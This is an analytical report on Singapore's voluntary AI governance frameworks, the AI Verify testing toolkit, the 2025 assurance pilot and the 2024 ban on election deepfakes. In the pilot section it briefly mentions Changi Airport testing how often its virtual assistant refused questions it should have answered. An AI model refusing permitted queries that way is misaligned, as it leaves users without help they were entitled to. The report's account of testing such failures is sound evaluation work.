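# Singapore's voluntary approach to AI governance and its targeted laws, 2019–2025

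## The voluntary framework and its testing toolkit, 2019–2022

Singapore steers the use of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through guidance that companies are not required to follow. It has no equivalent of the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI across all sectors. From January 2019 its agencies published voluntary frameworks, and from May 2022 they offered companies software for testing their own AI systems. Parliament has legislated only against particular harms, most visibly in October 2024, when it banned realistic fabricated depictions of election candidates.

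Two agencies wrote the early documents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) promotes and regulates the communications and media sectors. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) is the data protection regulator. However, according to a footnote in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 designates IMDA as the PDPC, and in 2020 one official, Tan Kiat How, headed both. Both are under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, which was called the Ministry of Communications and Information until 2024.

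The PDPC can act against a company that mishandles personal data, because that breaches the 2012 Act, but disregarding the AI guidance breaks no law. The PDPC states that companies adopting the guidance must still comply with existing law, including the separate rules for sectors such as finance and health care. Adoption can help a company show customers or regulators that it had accountable practices for managing and protecting data.

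### The Model Framework from a company's side

The PDPC released the first edition of the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework) at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019, and the second at the following year's meeting. Both editions address organisations that deploy AI at scale. They do not cover firms that only acquire AI features by updating off-the-shelf software. They also exclude government bodies, which follow internal guidelines, according to *AI Verify*, an explanatory article from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. The PDPC left legal liability, intellectual property and effects on employment for others to study.

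The framework has two main principles. Organisations that use AI in decisions should make the decision process explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric, meaning that people's well-being and safety come first in design and use. The PDPC acknowledged that nobody can achieve perfect explainability, transparency or fairness, but wanted companies to come as close as they could. These principles give little specific guidance, and the PDPC did not claim to have invented them. It aimed to turn ideas already circulating internationally into steps companies could take in four areas: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with those affected.

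An insurer that wants to use AI to approve applications and set premiums would first decide who is responsible for assessing the risks, monitoring the model after launch and training the staff who read its output. An existing risk committee can take this on, provided that senior management and the board support it. The PDPC cites Mastercard as one example. The company scores each proposed AI project for risk and sends the high-risk ones to a council that includes its chief data, privacy and information security officers. Low-risk projects go straight to model development.

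Next the insurer has to decide how much control to leave with people. The PDPC distinguishes three arrangements:

- *Human-in-the-loop*: the AI system only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts on the recommendation.
- *Human-over-the-loop*: the system runs by itself while a person supervises, adjusts its settings and can take over when something unexpected happens. The PDPC's example is a driver who changes the route on a navigation system mid-journey.
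- *Human-out-of-the-loop*: the system decides and acts, and no person can override it.

The company chooses among them by placing the decision on a two-by-two matrix. One axis is the probability that the decision harms the person or organisation it concerns, and the other is the severity of that harm.

In the text's low-harm example, an online shop wants to recommend food products automatically, based on customers' browsing and purchases. The shop first defines the harm as a recommendation that does not meet the customer's needs. It then judges the severity to be low because the customer still decides whether to buy. The probability of harm may be high or low, depending on how good the system is, but this matters little when the severity is so low. The shop therefore takes a human-out-of-the-loop approach, with regular reviews.

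Medical diagnosis is at the other end because a wrong diagnosis can seriously harm a patient. The AI system may suggest possible conditions and treatments, but the doctor makes the final decision. The system must show which factors it used and how much weight each carried so that the doctor can judge its suggestions. Suade Labs, whose software helps financial institutions meet reporting rules, also left the final decision to a person, because reading the output correctly takes expert knowledge and a mistake could put a client in breach of regulation. For tuning the model, Suade chose a human-over-the-loop approach instead, because some clients would rather have the software miss a few items than raise false alarms.

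The matrix gives companies less guidance than it appears to. The PDPC does not assign a level of oversight to each of the four cells, and it leaves companies to measure probability and severity themselves. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how a company defines harm. In the food shop example, the first edition of the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) added a scenario in which the system keeps promoting sugary drinks to certain customers, and advised the shop to adjust it in view of concern about diabetes. The system seems nearly harmless if the shop counts only unwanted recommendations as harm, but less so if it also counts diabetes. The 2020 edition dropped the drinks and kept a general reminder that norms change.

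Human oversight also depends on whether it is feasible. Grab, the Singapore ride-hailing company, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. It took people out of the loop partly because nobody could review allocations at that speed and partly because a poor one seldom endangers anyone. But the PDPC also cites driverless vehicles, which can kill people, as a case where a human in the loop is impractical. For safety-critical systems, it advises that a person should be able to take control or, failing that, shut the system down safely.

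Operations management, the third area, concerns the data and the model. Our insurer would record where its data came from, check whether the data under-represent some groups, and test the finished model on different demographic groups. It should be able to explain how the model reaches a prediction, though a technical explanation may not help the customer understand. The PDPC suggests offering a counterfactual instead, such as telling a borrower that the loan would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower. If no explanation is practical, the company can at least document repeatability, meaning that the same facts produce the same decision.

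Communication comes last. The insurer would tell applicants that it uses AI, how the decision may affect them and whether they can get it reversed. It need not let them opt out; whether it should depends on the possible harm, the cost of running a parallel process and several other factors. A company that offers no opt-out should consider offering a review. The PDPC thinks it reasonable for a human to review a fully automated decision that materially affects the customer.

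### What the second edition added

The January 2020 edition kept this structure and added the company illustrations, a clearer account of the supervisor's role in human-over-the-loop, and reversibility and feasibility as factors to consider alongside probability and severity. It also introduced new technical measures. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working despite errors or strange input, and companies can probe it with adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail. Reproducibility means that an independent team can get the same results using the company's documentation. (Repeatability, already in the 2019 text, concerns consistency inside the company.) Auditability is readiness for an outside assessment. Because these measures cost money, the PDPC advised companies to reserve the expensive ones for the features that affect people most.

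The 2020 edition suggested more measures than the 2019 edition but recommended them less strongly. In the 2019 edition, companies "should" have internal governance structures and "should" disclose whether their products use AI. In the 2020 edition, they "can consider" a system of risk controls and "are encouraged" to disclose AI use. Neither wording is binding, so the change had no legal effect.

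The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), a self-assessment guide, came out alongside the framework. IMDA and the PDPC developed the guide with the Forum, and more than 60 organisations contributed. It is a long list of questions, each with practices to consider. The questions include whether the company assessed the probability and severity of harm to those affected, whether it tested the model on different demographic groups, and whether the data is up to date.

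The guide is more practical than the matrix on human involvement. It recommends a human in the loop where judgement can significantly improve the decision, such as pricing a bid for commodities worth millions of dollars. It recommends no human in the loop where a system makes thousands or millions of tiny decisions, such as restocking a shop. For cases in between, it suggests that staff review any result below a set confidence threshold. The World Economic Forum also warns companies not to attempt everything in the guide, because much of it will not apply to them.

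### AI Verify

Answers to a questionnaire depend on the company's honesty. With AI Verify, IMDA and the PDPC let companies support their answers with test results. Josephine Teo, the minister for communications and information, announced it at Davos in May 2022. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) described it as a "minimum viable product", a version with just enough features for early users to try. Ten companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines, had already tested it or given feedback.

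AI Verify consists of a testing framework, which sets out what to examine, and a software toolkit, which runs the technical tests and records the other checks. The framework refers to eleven principles, and at launch companies could assess themselves against eight of them. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI site, describes software tests for explainability, robustness and fairness, and process checks for all eight principles. A process check is a search for documentary evidence that the company did something. The table shows the methods at launch and the number of process checks now listed in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, 106 in all.

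| Principle | Method at launch, 2022 | Process checks now |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Process checks | 15 |
| Explainability | Software test and process checks | 1 |
| Repeatability and reproducibility | Process checks | 10 |
| Safety | Process checks | 17 |
| Security | Not yet assessed | 14 |
| Robustness | Software test and process checks | 10 |
| Fairness | Software test and process checks | 6 |
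| Data governance | Not yet assessed | 4 |
| Accountability | Process checks | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | Process checks | 9 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Not yet assessed | 6 |

For explainability, the software estimates how much each input contributed to the model's output, using established open-source methods. For robustness, it checks whether the model still performs as expected on unexpected input. For fairness, the company names the attributes it considers sensitive, such as sex or race, and the software then compares the model's output with known correct answers to see whether those attributes skew the results. The process checks are typically cruder. For transparency, one calls for an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document itself.

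The toolkit then generates a report that presents the results of the technical tests, with help in interpreting them, and lists which documents for the process checks are present and which are missing. The toolkit runs on the company's own machines, so neither the model nor the data has to leave the company. The report contains no verdict. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the launch version set no thresholds because the technology and the methods for testing it were changing too fast, but that IMDA intended to develop some as more companies used the tool.

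AI Verify verifies a company's own claims about its system. According to the Ministry of Communications and Information, it does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from risk and bias. It helps a buyer who wants to know whether a claim is true. It is much less useful to someone harmed in a way the company's claims did not cover, or by a bias involving an attribute the company did not name.

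The first versions could also test only a narrow range of models. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) lists models that learn from labelled examples to sort cases into categories or predict a number. It excludes generative AI, although ChatGPT had been public for half a year by then. The Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes a second version of the toolkit that handles models that work on tables or images. Project Moonshot, a separate tool dating from May 2024, tests applications built on large language models, and in May 2025 IMDA extended the testing framework itself to generative AI. A starter kit for testing AI agents, which carry out actions with limited human direction, followed in October 2026. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that it covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it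 makes.

In June 2023 IMDA released the toolkit's code to the public and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary, to look after it. According to iTnews Asia's *IMDA sets up AI Verify Foundation*, the foundation's tasks are to build a community that contributes code and standards, to provide neutral ground for discussing AI testing, and to promote its adoption. The foundation's premier members now include Amazon's cloud business, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce. These companies know a great deal about testing AI, but they also sell the kind of system that the tests examine.

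### Uptake, and the objection to self-assessment

In April 2023 the MP He Ting Ru asked the government whether it was reviewing its approach to AI governance, given the rules then under discussion in the European Union and China. The Ministry of Communications and Information's reply, *MCI Response to PQ on Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), named DBS, HSBC, Visa and Microsoft as adopters of the Model Framework. It also said that over 50 companies were interested in AI Verify, a figure that measures interest rather than use. As AI Verify approached its first anniversary, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that it would probably need wider recognition and adoption to succeed, which would depend on its cost, its perceived value and its fit with rules abroad.

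Later figures are larger but measure other things. The foundation had 120 members in 2024, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*, but a member need not have tested anything. A 2025 pilot comes closer to evidence of practice because outside firms tested real applications. It paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were using generative AI in their work, across ten industries, according to an IMDA release on PR Newswire. The sample was small, and all the organisations were volunteers.

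None of these numbers shows whether adopters behave differently than they would have anyway. The company illustrations in the Model Framework do not show this either, and in two of them the pressure came from a binding rule or a regulator with powers in another country, not from the framework. Pymetrics, which assesses job applicants, checks its models against a rule from US employment law. Under that rule, if a model selects 50 of 100 men, it must select at least 40 of 100 women. Symphony AyasdiAI documents how it builds its models because its clients, mostly US banks, have to prove to the Federal Reserve that the models are accurate. These are good practices, and PDPC was right to publicise them.

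The main weakness of voluntary self-assessment is that a company faces no consequences for assessing itself carelessly, too generously or not at all. In AI Verify, the company chooses the system to test, names the sensitive attributes, sets its own benchmarks and keeps the report. Because it can withhold a bad result, the reports customers see will tend to be favourable, and customers cannot know how many others exist.

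The government has responded that self-assessment is a starting point for testing. The launch article on the OECD's site, *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, uses almost those words and looks ahead to independent testers and bodies that would certify their reports. Officials also expect companies to test partly out of commercial self-interest, since a company that can demonstrate what its system does should find it easier to win trust. In its reply to He, the Ministry of Communications and Information promised to keep reviewing the technology and the effectiveness of its approach, as it had done with data use, cybersecurity, misinformation and online harms.

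After the 2025 pilot, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA introduced some independent testing through a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which an outside firm runs the tests. The results remain confidential to the two parties, under the terms in the foundation's *AIVF Sandbox Overview*. Regulators may observe, but participants can exclude them, according to the foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

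In 2026 the foundation began to accredit testing firms, a scheme that IMDA presented in October as one of three new safety initiatives, as reported in AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). A firm has to show technical competence, a relevant track record and sound finances, and the accreditation lasts twelve months. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation certifies the tester's competence and does not guarantee that any system is safe. Accreditation deals with the part of the objection about companies marking their own work. There is still no penalty, and the programme does not oblige a company to hire a tester or to publish what the tester finds.

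## Generative AI and the decision against a general law, 2023–2024

Parliament could have backed this guidance with penalties. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several MPs asked whether binding rules were coming. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images or other media, whereas the Model Framework had mainly dealt with systems that predict or classify.

The Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) had declined to legislate before generative AI spread. In a reply to the MP Leon Perera, MCI (2020) said it had no immediate plans for new laws because AI was "still nascent". The policy had not changed when *Singapore to shape the future of international AI standards* (2023), by the law firm Clifford Chance, noted that Singapore had chosen "for the time being" to rely on existing rules and guidance. In February 2024 Denise Wong, an assistant chief executive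 of IMDA, said, "We are not looking at regulation" (TimesLIVE, *Scan CVs, customise curriculums*, 2024). In May 2024 Josephine Teo, the minister in charge, said the government had no immediate plans for an overarching AI law (Teo, *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

Officials gave five reasons for this, and some are much better than others.

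### The reasons and the objections

The government most often argued that AI is too varied for one law. In a follow-up to her April 2023 question, the opposition MP He Ting Ru asked what would protect citizens from scams that use AI, such as voice cloning. Janil Puthucheary, the senior minister of state, replied that her question assumed AI was "one thing", as recorded in the Leader of the Opposition's *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2023). He described AI as a group of technologies whose effects differ by field, and said the government would deal with AI scams through its work on scams, fraud and cybersecurity. In July the MP Tin Pei Ling asked about a new body to regulate AI. MCI (2023) answered that a one-size-fits-all approach would not work for a technology with so many uses, and that the government could not anticipate every risk.

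This is a good argument against one uniform rule, but a general AI law can set different rules for different uses. The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as ranking job applicants. Soon and Tan (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, recommended a similar system of tiers. They objected that under the Model Framework each company rates its own risk. A legislature also does not have to foresee every risk. Soon and Tan suggested legal duties to assess a system's risks before using it and to let people challenge decisions that harm them, neither of which depends on a list of possible harms.

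Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, said the state did not yet know enough, which was a more persuasive reason. In *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum 2023* (2023), he said in November 2023 that governments had to gain experience with AI and learn its pitfalls to regulate it well. The people making the breakthroughs worked in universities and companies, he said, and knew much more than officials did. Teo compared AI with early cars, which manufacturers sold to the masses before anyone understood all the dangers or knew which measures would reduce them. She wanted research to come first so that later laws would rest on evidence. *Governing AI* (2025), an article in the civil service journal ETHOS, added that people might come to doubt the effectiveness of laws passed too early.

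Europe's experience lends this some support. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Yeong, *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation*, 2024), but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Yeong also argues that effective regulation requires objective ways to measure whether a company meets a standard (Singapore Law Watch copy). Those methods were still immature in 2024.

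However, a voluntary system is a slow way to gain experience. If companies know more than the government, the government could require them to share some of what they know. A duty to report serious failures, for example, would produce evidence without restricting what anyone builds. The argument also has no end point. MCI called AI nascent in 2020, and in January 2025 ETHOS still said that the government would monitor developments to assess whether a law was needed, without saying what would establish that need. Teo's comparison with cars is only about timing, since governments eventually made speed limits and seatbelts compulsory.

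Teo's main argument in May 2024 was that existing law covers much of the harm. She gave three examples. The government can order corrections to online falsehoods whether or not AI produced them. Employers are responsible for biased hiring however the bias arises. And Parliament had updated the Penal Code so that threatening to distribute intimate images is a crime even when the images are fake. The examples of falsehoods and intimate images are convincing. The hiring example was weaker at the time because it relied on guidelines and on a workplace fairness law that Parliament had not yet passed.

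Teo herself acknowledged the larger gap, saying that dealing with harmful effects is quite different from preventing them through proper design. He Ting Ru later made a related distinction between "content harm" and "design harm". In *Speech by He Ting Ru on MDDI Indecent AI Content*, she gave the example of a child who keeps scrolling past bedtime because the platform makes it almost impossible to stop. The child can come to harm even if no single item on the screen is unlawful. Her example concerns social media, but a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence raises the same problem. In the same speech, she asked how schools deal with pupils' attachment to chatbots. Laws against particular kinds of content or conduct do little about design harm.

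The government also wanted to leave companies room to innovate. Wong spoke of an ecosystem in which companies are comfortable and can deploy AI safely. According to an interview published by the technology conference Asia Tech x Singapore, this concern dates back to a 2019 review of the Penal Code, which rejected regulating AI through criminal law because that would drive innovation elsewhere. In 2025, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong was still defending a "very light touch" (quoted in Harjani, 2025, *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation*).

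The best evidence for this view concerns small companies. Soon and Tan, who favoured legislation, conceded that small firms might be unwilling or unable to comply with strict rules, and counted close to 600 AI start-ups in Singapore. But this supports keeping duties light for small firms and has little bearing on banks and large technology companies. The view is also in tension with Teo's claim that good governance enables innovation. If she is right, the question is which rules would do more harm than good, and she gave no estimate of that in her speech.

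Companies also had more of a say than the people their systems affect. The paper *Governing intelligence* describes Singapore's approach as consensus-building among stakeholders, "particularly government and industry but also citizens". In February 2024, See Jinli Jean, a nominated MP, asked whether the ministry would consult workers and consumer groups, and not only technology firms, on its draft rules for generative AI, and proposed a licensing model to pay the owners of training data (MCI, 2024).

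Finally, officials wanted Singapore's rules to fit those of other countries. In November 2023 Teo told the MP Louis Chua that international alignment gives businesses and citizens more certainty, as recorded in the Leader of the Opposition's *Government's Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023). The month before, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had finished matching AI Verify to the American framework for managing AI risk. This helps companies that have to satisfy customers in both countries.

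Soon and Tan found that countries largely agree on the principles but differ on enforcement. The EU and China chose binding rules, while the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States published voluntary guidance. Singapore could have aligned itself with either group, so alignment alone did not settle whether its rules should be binding. In July 2024, Teo said the future looked "messy" without an agreed international framework (Kok, 2024, *Singapore minister says future without international AI framework 'messy'*). If so, agreement may take a long time. Teo did not propose to wait on everything, and said in the same interview that deepfakes during elections needed specific laws.

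### The generative-AI framework

Meanwhile the government extended its guidance. On 30 May 2024 Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat announced a framework for generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has nine dimensions:

- *Accountability*: the companies that build and supply a system settle who is responsible for what, and users have a route to compensation.
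- *Data*: developers use good-quality data, and policymakers clarify how privacy law applies to training and help resolve disputes over copyright.
- *Trusted development and deployment*: companies follow common safety practices and disclose what they have done.
- *Incident reporting*: companies find, report and fix failures.
- *Testing and assurance*: outside firms test systems, eventually to common standards.
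- *Security*: developers protect models against new kinds of attack, such as harmful instructions in ordinary language.
- *Content provenance*: people can find out where content came from and whether AI made or altered it.
- *Safety and alignment research*: countries cooperate on keeping models in line with human intentions and values.
- *AI for public good*: more people get access to AI, public agencies use it better, and workers learn new skills.

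The Model Framework addresses companies that deploy AI, but generative AI involves more parties: one company trains a model, another builds a product on it, a third may host the product, and a member of the public uses it. The Foundation proposes to divide responsibility according to control, as cloud companies already divide security work with their customers. A retailer that builds a chatbot on a closed model cannot change the model, but it can filter what goes in and comes out. If it uses a model that anyone can download, it has more control and should at least get its copy from a reputable platform to reduce the risk of tampering. Users also have duties, such as following the terms of use.

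Some harm will fall outside any such division. The Foundation notes that several developers already cover customers against copyright claims, and suggests studying no-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who caused the harm.

The 2024 framework also differs in kind from the Model Framework, which takes a company through a procedure, from naming a responsible person to informing customers. The new framework keeps those practices in its third dimension, but much of the rest describes what industry and governments still have to work out. For instance, the Foundation compares disclosure to food labels and lists what a label might cover: training data, computing infrastructure, test results, safety measures, known risks, intended use and the protection of users' data. It leaves the baseline for disclosure to industry, or to governments and third parties. IMDA's later guidelines on transparency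 for chatbots are also voluntary, according to the renamed ministry, MDDI.

Parts of the framework suggest a role for legislation. The Foundation says policymakers could define risk thresholds above which a model would face additional oversight, and that governments should consider updating their legal frameworks so that people can obtain redress for new kinds of harm. This seems inconsistent with Wong's statement three months earlier.

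Companies still have to decide much about incident reporting for themselves. Before anything goes wrong, a developer should give outside researchers a way to report weaknesses. The Foundation borrows the procedure from software security, where a company typically has 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it and crediting the finder. The developer should also monitor its system so that it notices malfunctions before users do. After an incident, it needs an internal process for notifying people and repairing the fault. Depending on how serious the incident was and how far AI was involved, it may also need to tell the public and the government.

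The framework does not define a severe incident or set a deadline for reporting one. It recommends defining the threshold and keeping reporting proportionate, and it cites the EU's AI Act as a reference point. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights. A Singapore company with a comparable failure can follow the framework and still conclude that it need not tell the government, unless another law requires it.

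The framework describes two techniques for content provenance. A digital watermark is a hidden signal that algorithms can insert into an image or recording and later detect. At the time, only the company that inserted a watermark could read it, because there was no common standard. Cryptographic provenance gives a file a protected record of its origin and edits. A group of companies including Adobe and Microsoft is developing an open standard for these records.

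The Foundation mainly asks companies to pass this information on to the person viewing the content. A company that makes an image generator would add the watermark or record, and a publisher or social media platform would preserve and display it. The Foundation wants the industry to agree on which edits need a label, since a fully AI-generated image differs from a photograph with one retouched corner. It also asks companies to keep the details simple and help educate users.

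The Foundation acknowledges that people can strip the information out, that few consumers understand it, and that a malicious user can avoid the tools or exploit them to make a fake look authentic. It concludes that technical measures will probably need enforcement mechanisms alongside them. Soon and Tan had gone further in 2023 and proposed that the law require labels on AI-generated content. Labels would help with honest companies, but someone who fabricates a video to deceive voters is unlikely to label it. Parliament dealt with that case separately, through the October 2024 ban.

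### Project Moonshot and the 2025 pilot

Project Moonshot, which Teo launched the day after Heng's announcement, is an open-source toolkit that can test both language models and the applications built on them. It combines benchmarking, which puts a standard set of questions to the model and scores the answers, with red-teaming, in which a tester acts as a hostile user. The toolkit also recommends a minimum set of tests and, according to ETHOS, is meant to present results that people without technical training can understand.

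Teo also announced that the AI Verify Foundation would develop a common benchmark with MLCommons, an AI testing group. The benchmark would check for hateful, toxic and violent content regardless of how a company used the model. A common benchmark makes models easier to compare, but the generative-AI framework says that benchmarking and red-teaming "still fall far short" of a robust assessment.

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, paired companies with outside testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) wanted to learn how to test a complete application in its actual setting, where the model works with a company's own data and software. Every application had to be in use or intended for use. Sixteen of the 17 were already live, though seven of those had only a limited group of users. Twelve served a company's own staff, and twelve had a human in the loop. Only three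 used a model to direct an agent's work, so the pilot provides little evidence about agentic AI.

Each company first chose the risks that mattered to it, and most worried about inaccurate or incomplete output. Their other concerns varied with the application. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its virtual assistant refused questions it should have answered. MIND Interview, which screens job candidates, compared outcomes by sex and race. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves public agencies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about content that might offend religious or racial sensitivities. A general benchmark cannot test for most of these risks, and only five of the 17 applications were tested with one. Testers relied more on application-specific data, red-teaming and simulations of unusual cases.

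Changi General Hospital had built an application that reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up in line with American guidelines. The hospital hoped eventually to use it widely without a person checking every summary. According to a case study by the AI Verify Foundation (2025), the testing firm SoftServe compared the application's output for about 100 anonymised reports with answers prepared by medical experts. SoftServe checked the facts and the recommendation separately, using a program that applied the guidelines as fixed rules.

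The application sometimes made the right recommendation even though it had extracted a fact wrongly. Several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, so an error may not affect one patient but could affect the next. Testing only the final recommendation would have missed these errors. The testers also concluded that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones, and suggested validating about 1,000. They considered an expert essential during and after implementation, which was not what the hospital had hoped for.

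Other participants reached similar conclusions. No company had suitable test data ready. Checking intermediate steps often helped to locate a fault, and the Foundation considers such checks necessary for agents. Many testers used one language model to grade another's output because people cannot review everything, but this requires careful design and checks against human judgement. IMDA and the Foundation said in EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* that human experts were essential at every stage.

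The pilot is the best example of the government gaining the experience that Lee had called for. It produced practical knowledge about testing but not much about failure. IMDA and the Foundation sought no access to the test results, which stayed with the companies and their testers. Confidentiality probably made it easier to recruit volunteers. But legislators deciding on binding rules would need to know how often the 17 applications went wrong and how badly, and they cannot learn this from the published findings.

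IMDA drew on the pilot for a draft starter kit of voluntary guidelines, which covers the risks of hallucination (a model making up false information), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants complained about the cost and complexity of testing. They asked for accredited testers and for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. Ideally, they wanted those standards linked to policy or regulation where that made sense.

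## The ban on fabricated depictions of election candidates, 2024–2025

On 9 September 2024, just over three months after announcing the generative-AI framework, the government introduced a bill to ban realistic fabricated depictions of candidates during elections. Parliament unanimously supported the bill, the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 (ELIONA), on 15 October. It took effect on 22 January 2025, ahead of a general election due by November, as noted in The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025).

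### Why the government legislated here

In May 2024 Josephine Teo had argued that existing law covered much of the harm AI could do. Elections were an exception, and she supported this mainly with two foreign cases in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (Teo, 2024).

Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording appeared online in which the candidate Michal Šimečka discussed electoral fraud with a journalist. Both quickly denied it, but it went viral around the pre-election silence period, when the media may not discuss the campaign. Šimečka lost after leading in the polls. Teo (2024), in *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill*, said that nobody could be certain whether the recording contributed to his loss. Teo added that political scientists mostly thought it had not decided the result by itself, but that the speculation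 was itself damaging.

The other case was in the United States, where automated phone calls in January 2024 used a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage Democrats from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The calls reached thousands of people, and the company that transmitted them was fined US$1 million.

The Slovak recording is the kind of content that ELIONA bans. According to MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024), online election advertising means material accessible from the internet, so the ban doesn't seem to cover ordinary phone calls like the American ones.

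Singapore already had some remedies. In May 2024, the Prime Minister's Office explained in a reply, *Recourse for political candidates affected by deepfake or fake news*, that the Returning Officer, who conducts elections, could order the removal of any online election advertising published on Polling Day or on Cooling-off Day, the day before. All such advertising is illegal on those two days. Earlier in a campaign, advertising is lawful, and the officer had no specific power to remove an advertisement for misrepresenting a candidate.

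An older offence covers anyone who knowingly publishes a false statement about a candidate's personal character or conduct to affect the election result. But the Elections Department's *Parliamentary Elections Act 1954* (2025) does not list it among the offences for which the Returning Officer can order removal. A prosecutor would have to prove in court, probably long after the vote, that the publisher knew the statement was false.

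The government could also order corrections, and sometimes removal, under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA), so the gap is narrower than it first appears. Teo (2025) later explained in *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025* that POFMA generally leaves a falsehood online beside the correction, and that the correction does not reach everyone who saw the falsehood. A short campaign also required clear rules in advance and someone accountable for confirming what was fake, a job ELIONA gave largely to the candidates.

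### What the ban covers

Content is illegal only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It is or includes *online election advertising*: online material that can reasonably be regarded as intended to help or harm a party's or candidate's electoral prospects.
- Someone generated or altered it, at least partly, by digital means.
- It shows a candidate saying what he or she never said, or doing what he or she never did.
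- It is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe the candidate said or did it.

The publisher must also have known, or have had reason to know, that the content was election advertising.

The ban covers content made with Photoshop, dubbing or splicing as well as generative AI. The Act's illustrations could be made with simple editing. In one, a video adds a long pause between two sentences that the candidate really spoke. In another, a candidate stands on vacant land and promises to build public housing "on this land". An editor then makes the candidate appear to be speaking at a temple, which changes the meaning of the promise without changing the words.

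Suppose a supporter writes a speech urging people to vote for a candidate, uses an AI system to make a convincing video of the candidate reading it, labels the video as AI-generated and posts it a week before Polling Day. The video is election advertising because it asks for votes. A person wrote the words, but software generated the pictures and voice, and the ban covers content that is only partly digitally generated. The candidate never gave the speech, but some viewers will believe otherwise if the video is well made. The video flatters the candidate, but the ban applies to favourable and unfavourable content alike.

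When the MP Vikram Nair raised partly AI-made content, Teo (2024) confirmed in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* that such a video would be illegal. Labelling the video does not make it legal, because some viewers will not notice the label and others can remove it before sharing the video. A label could still make a difference if it were so prominent that nobody could reasonably think the video was real, but a supporter who relied on one would be taking a risk.

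A fake meets the realism threshold if it convinces only some people, provided that their belief is reasonable. Teo listed signs of a realistic fake, such as a close match with the candidate's mannerisms, consistent lighting and a familiar rally site in the background. But she pointed out that audiences differ. Many MPs found it unbelievable that the prime minister would give investment advice on social media, yet they had all met residents who had fallen for scams of that kind.

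The ban runs from the writ of election, which formally begins the election, until polls close. In 2025 this was from 15 April to 3 May. After nominations close, the ban protects every nominated candidate. Before then, it protects only prospective candidates who have paid the election deposit and agreed to let the Elections Department publish their names on a public list. A party that wants to keep its line-up secret can pay the deposits and withhold consent, but its candidates then have no protection under ELIONA until nominations close.

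The ban exempts private and domestic messages. To decide whether a message is private, the Returning Officer considers how many people can see it, who may join the group and how the members are related. A login or subscription fee does not make a channel private, and Teo said that very large WhatsApp or Telegram groups that anyone can join should not count as private. The ban also exempts election news from an authorised news agency, which must have a newspaper permit or a broadcasting licence, and the minister can add exemptions by regulation. Someone who shares a fake has a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the depiction was false.

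### Declarations, directions and penalties

Enforcement normally begins when a candidate asks the Returning Officer to act and declares through an online form that the content is false. Teo gave these declarations significant weight because the government is unlikely to know what someone said in a private meeting. But a politician recorded saying something embarrassing has an obvious reason to call the recording fake, so officials also make their own technical assessment. One of their tools, AlchemiX, compares a suspected deepfake with a recording of the speaker's actual voice.

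Other candidates and members of the public can also report content. The officer may act without a declaration from the person depicted only in exceptional cases, such as when the facts are widely known.

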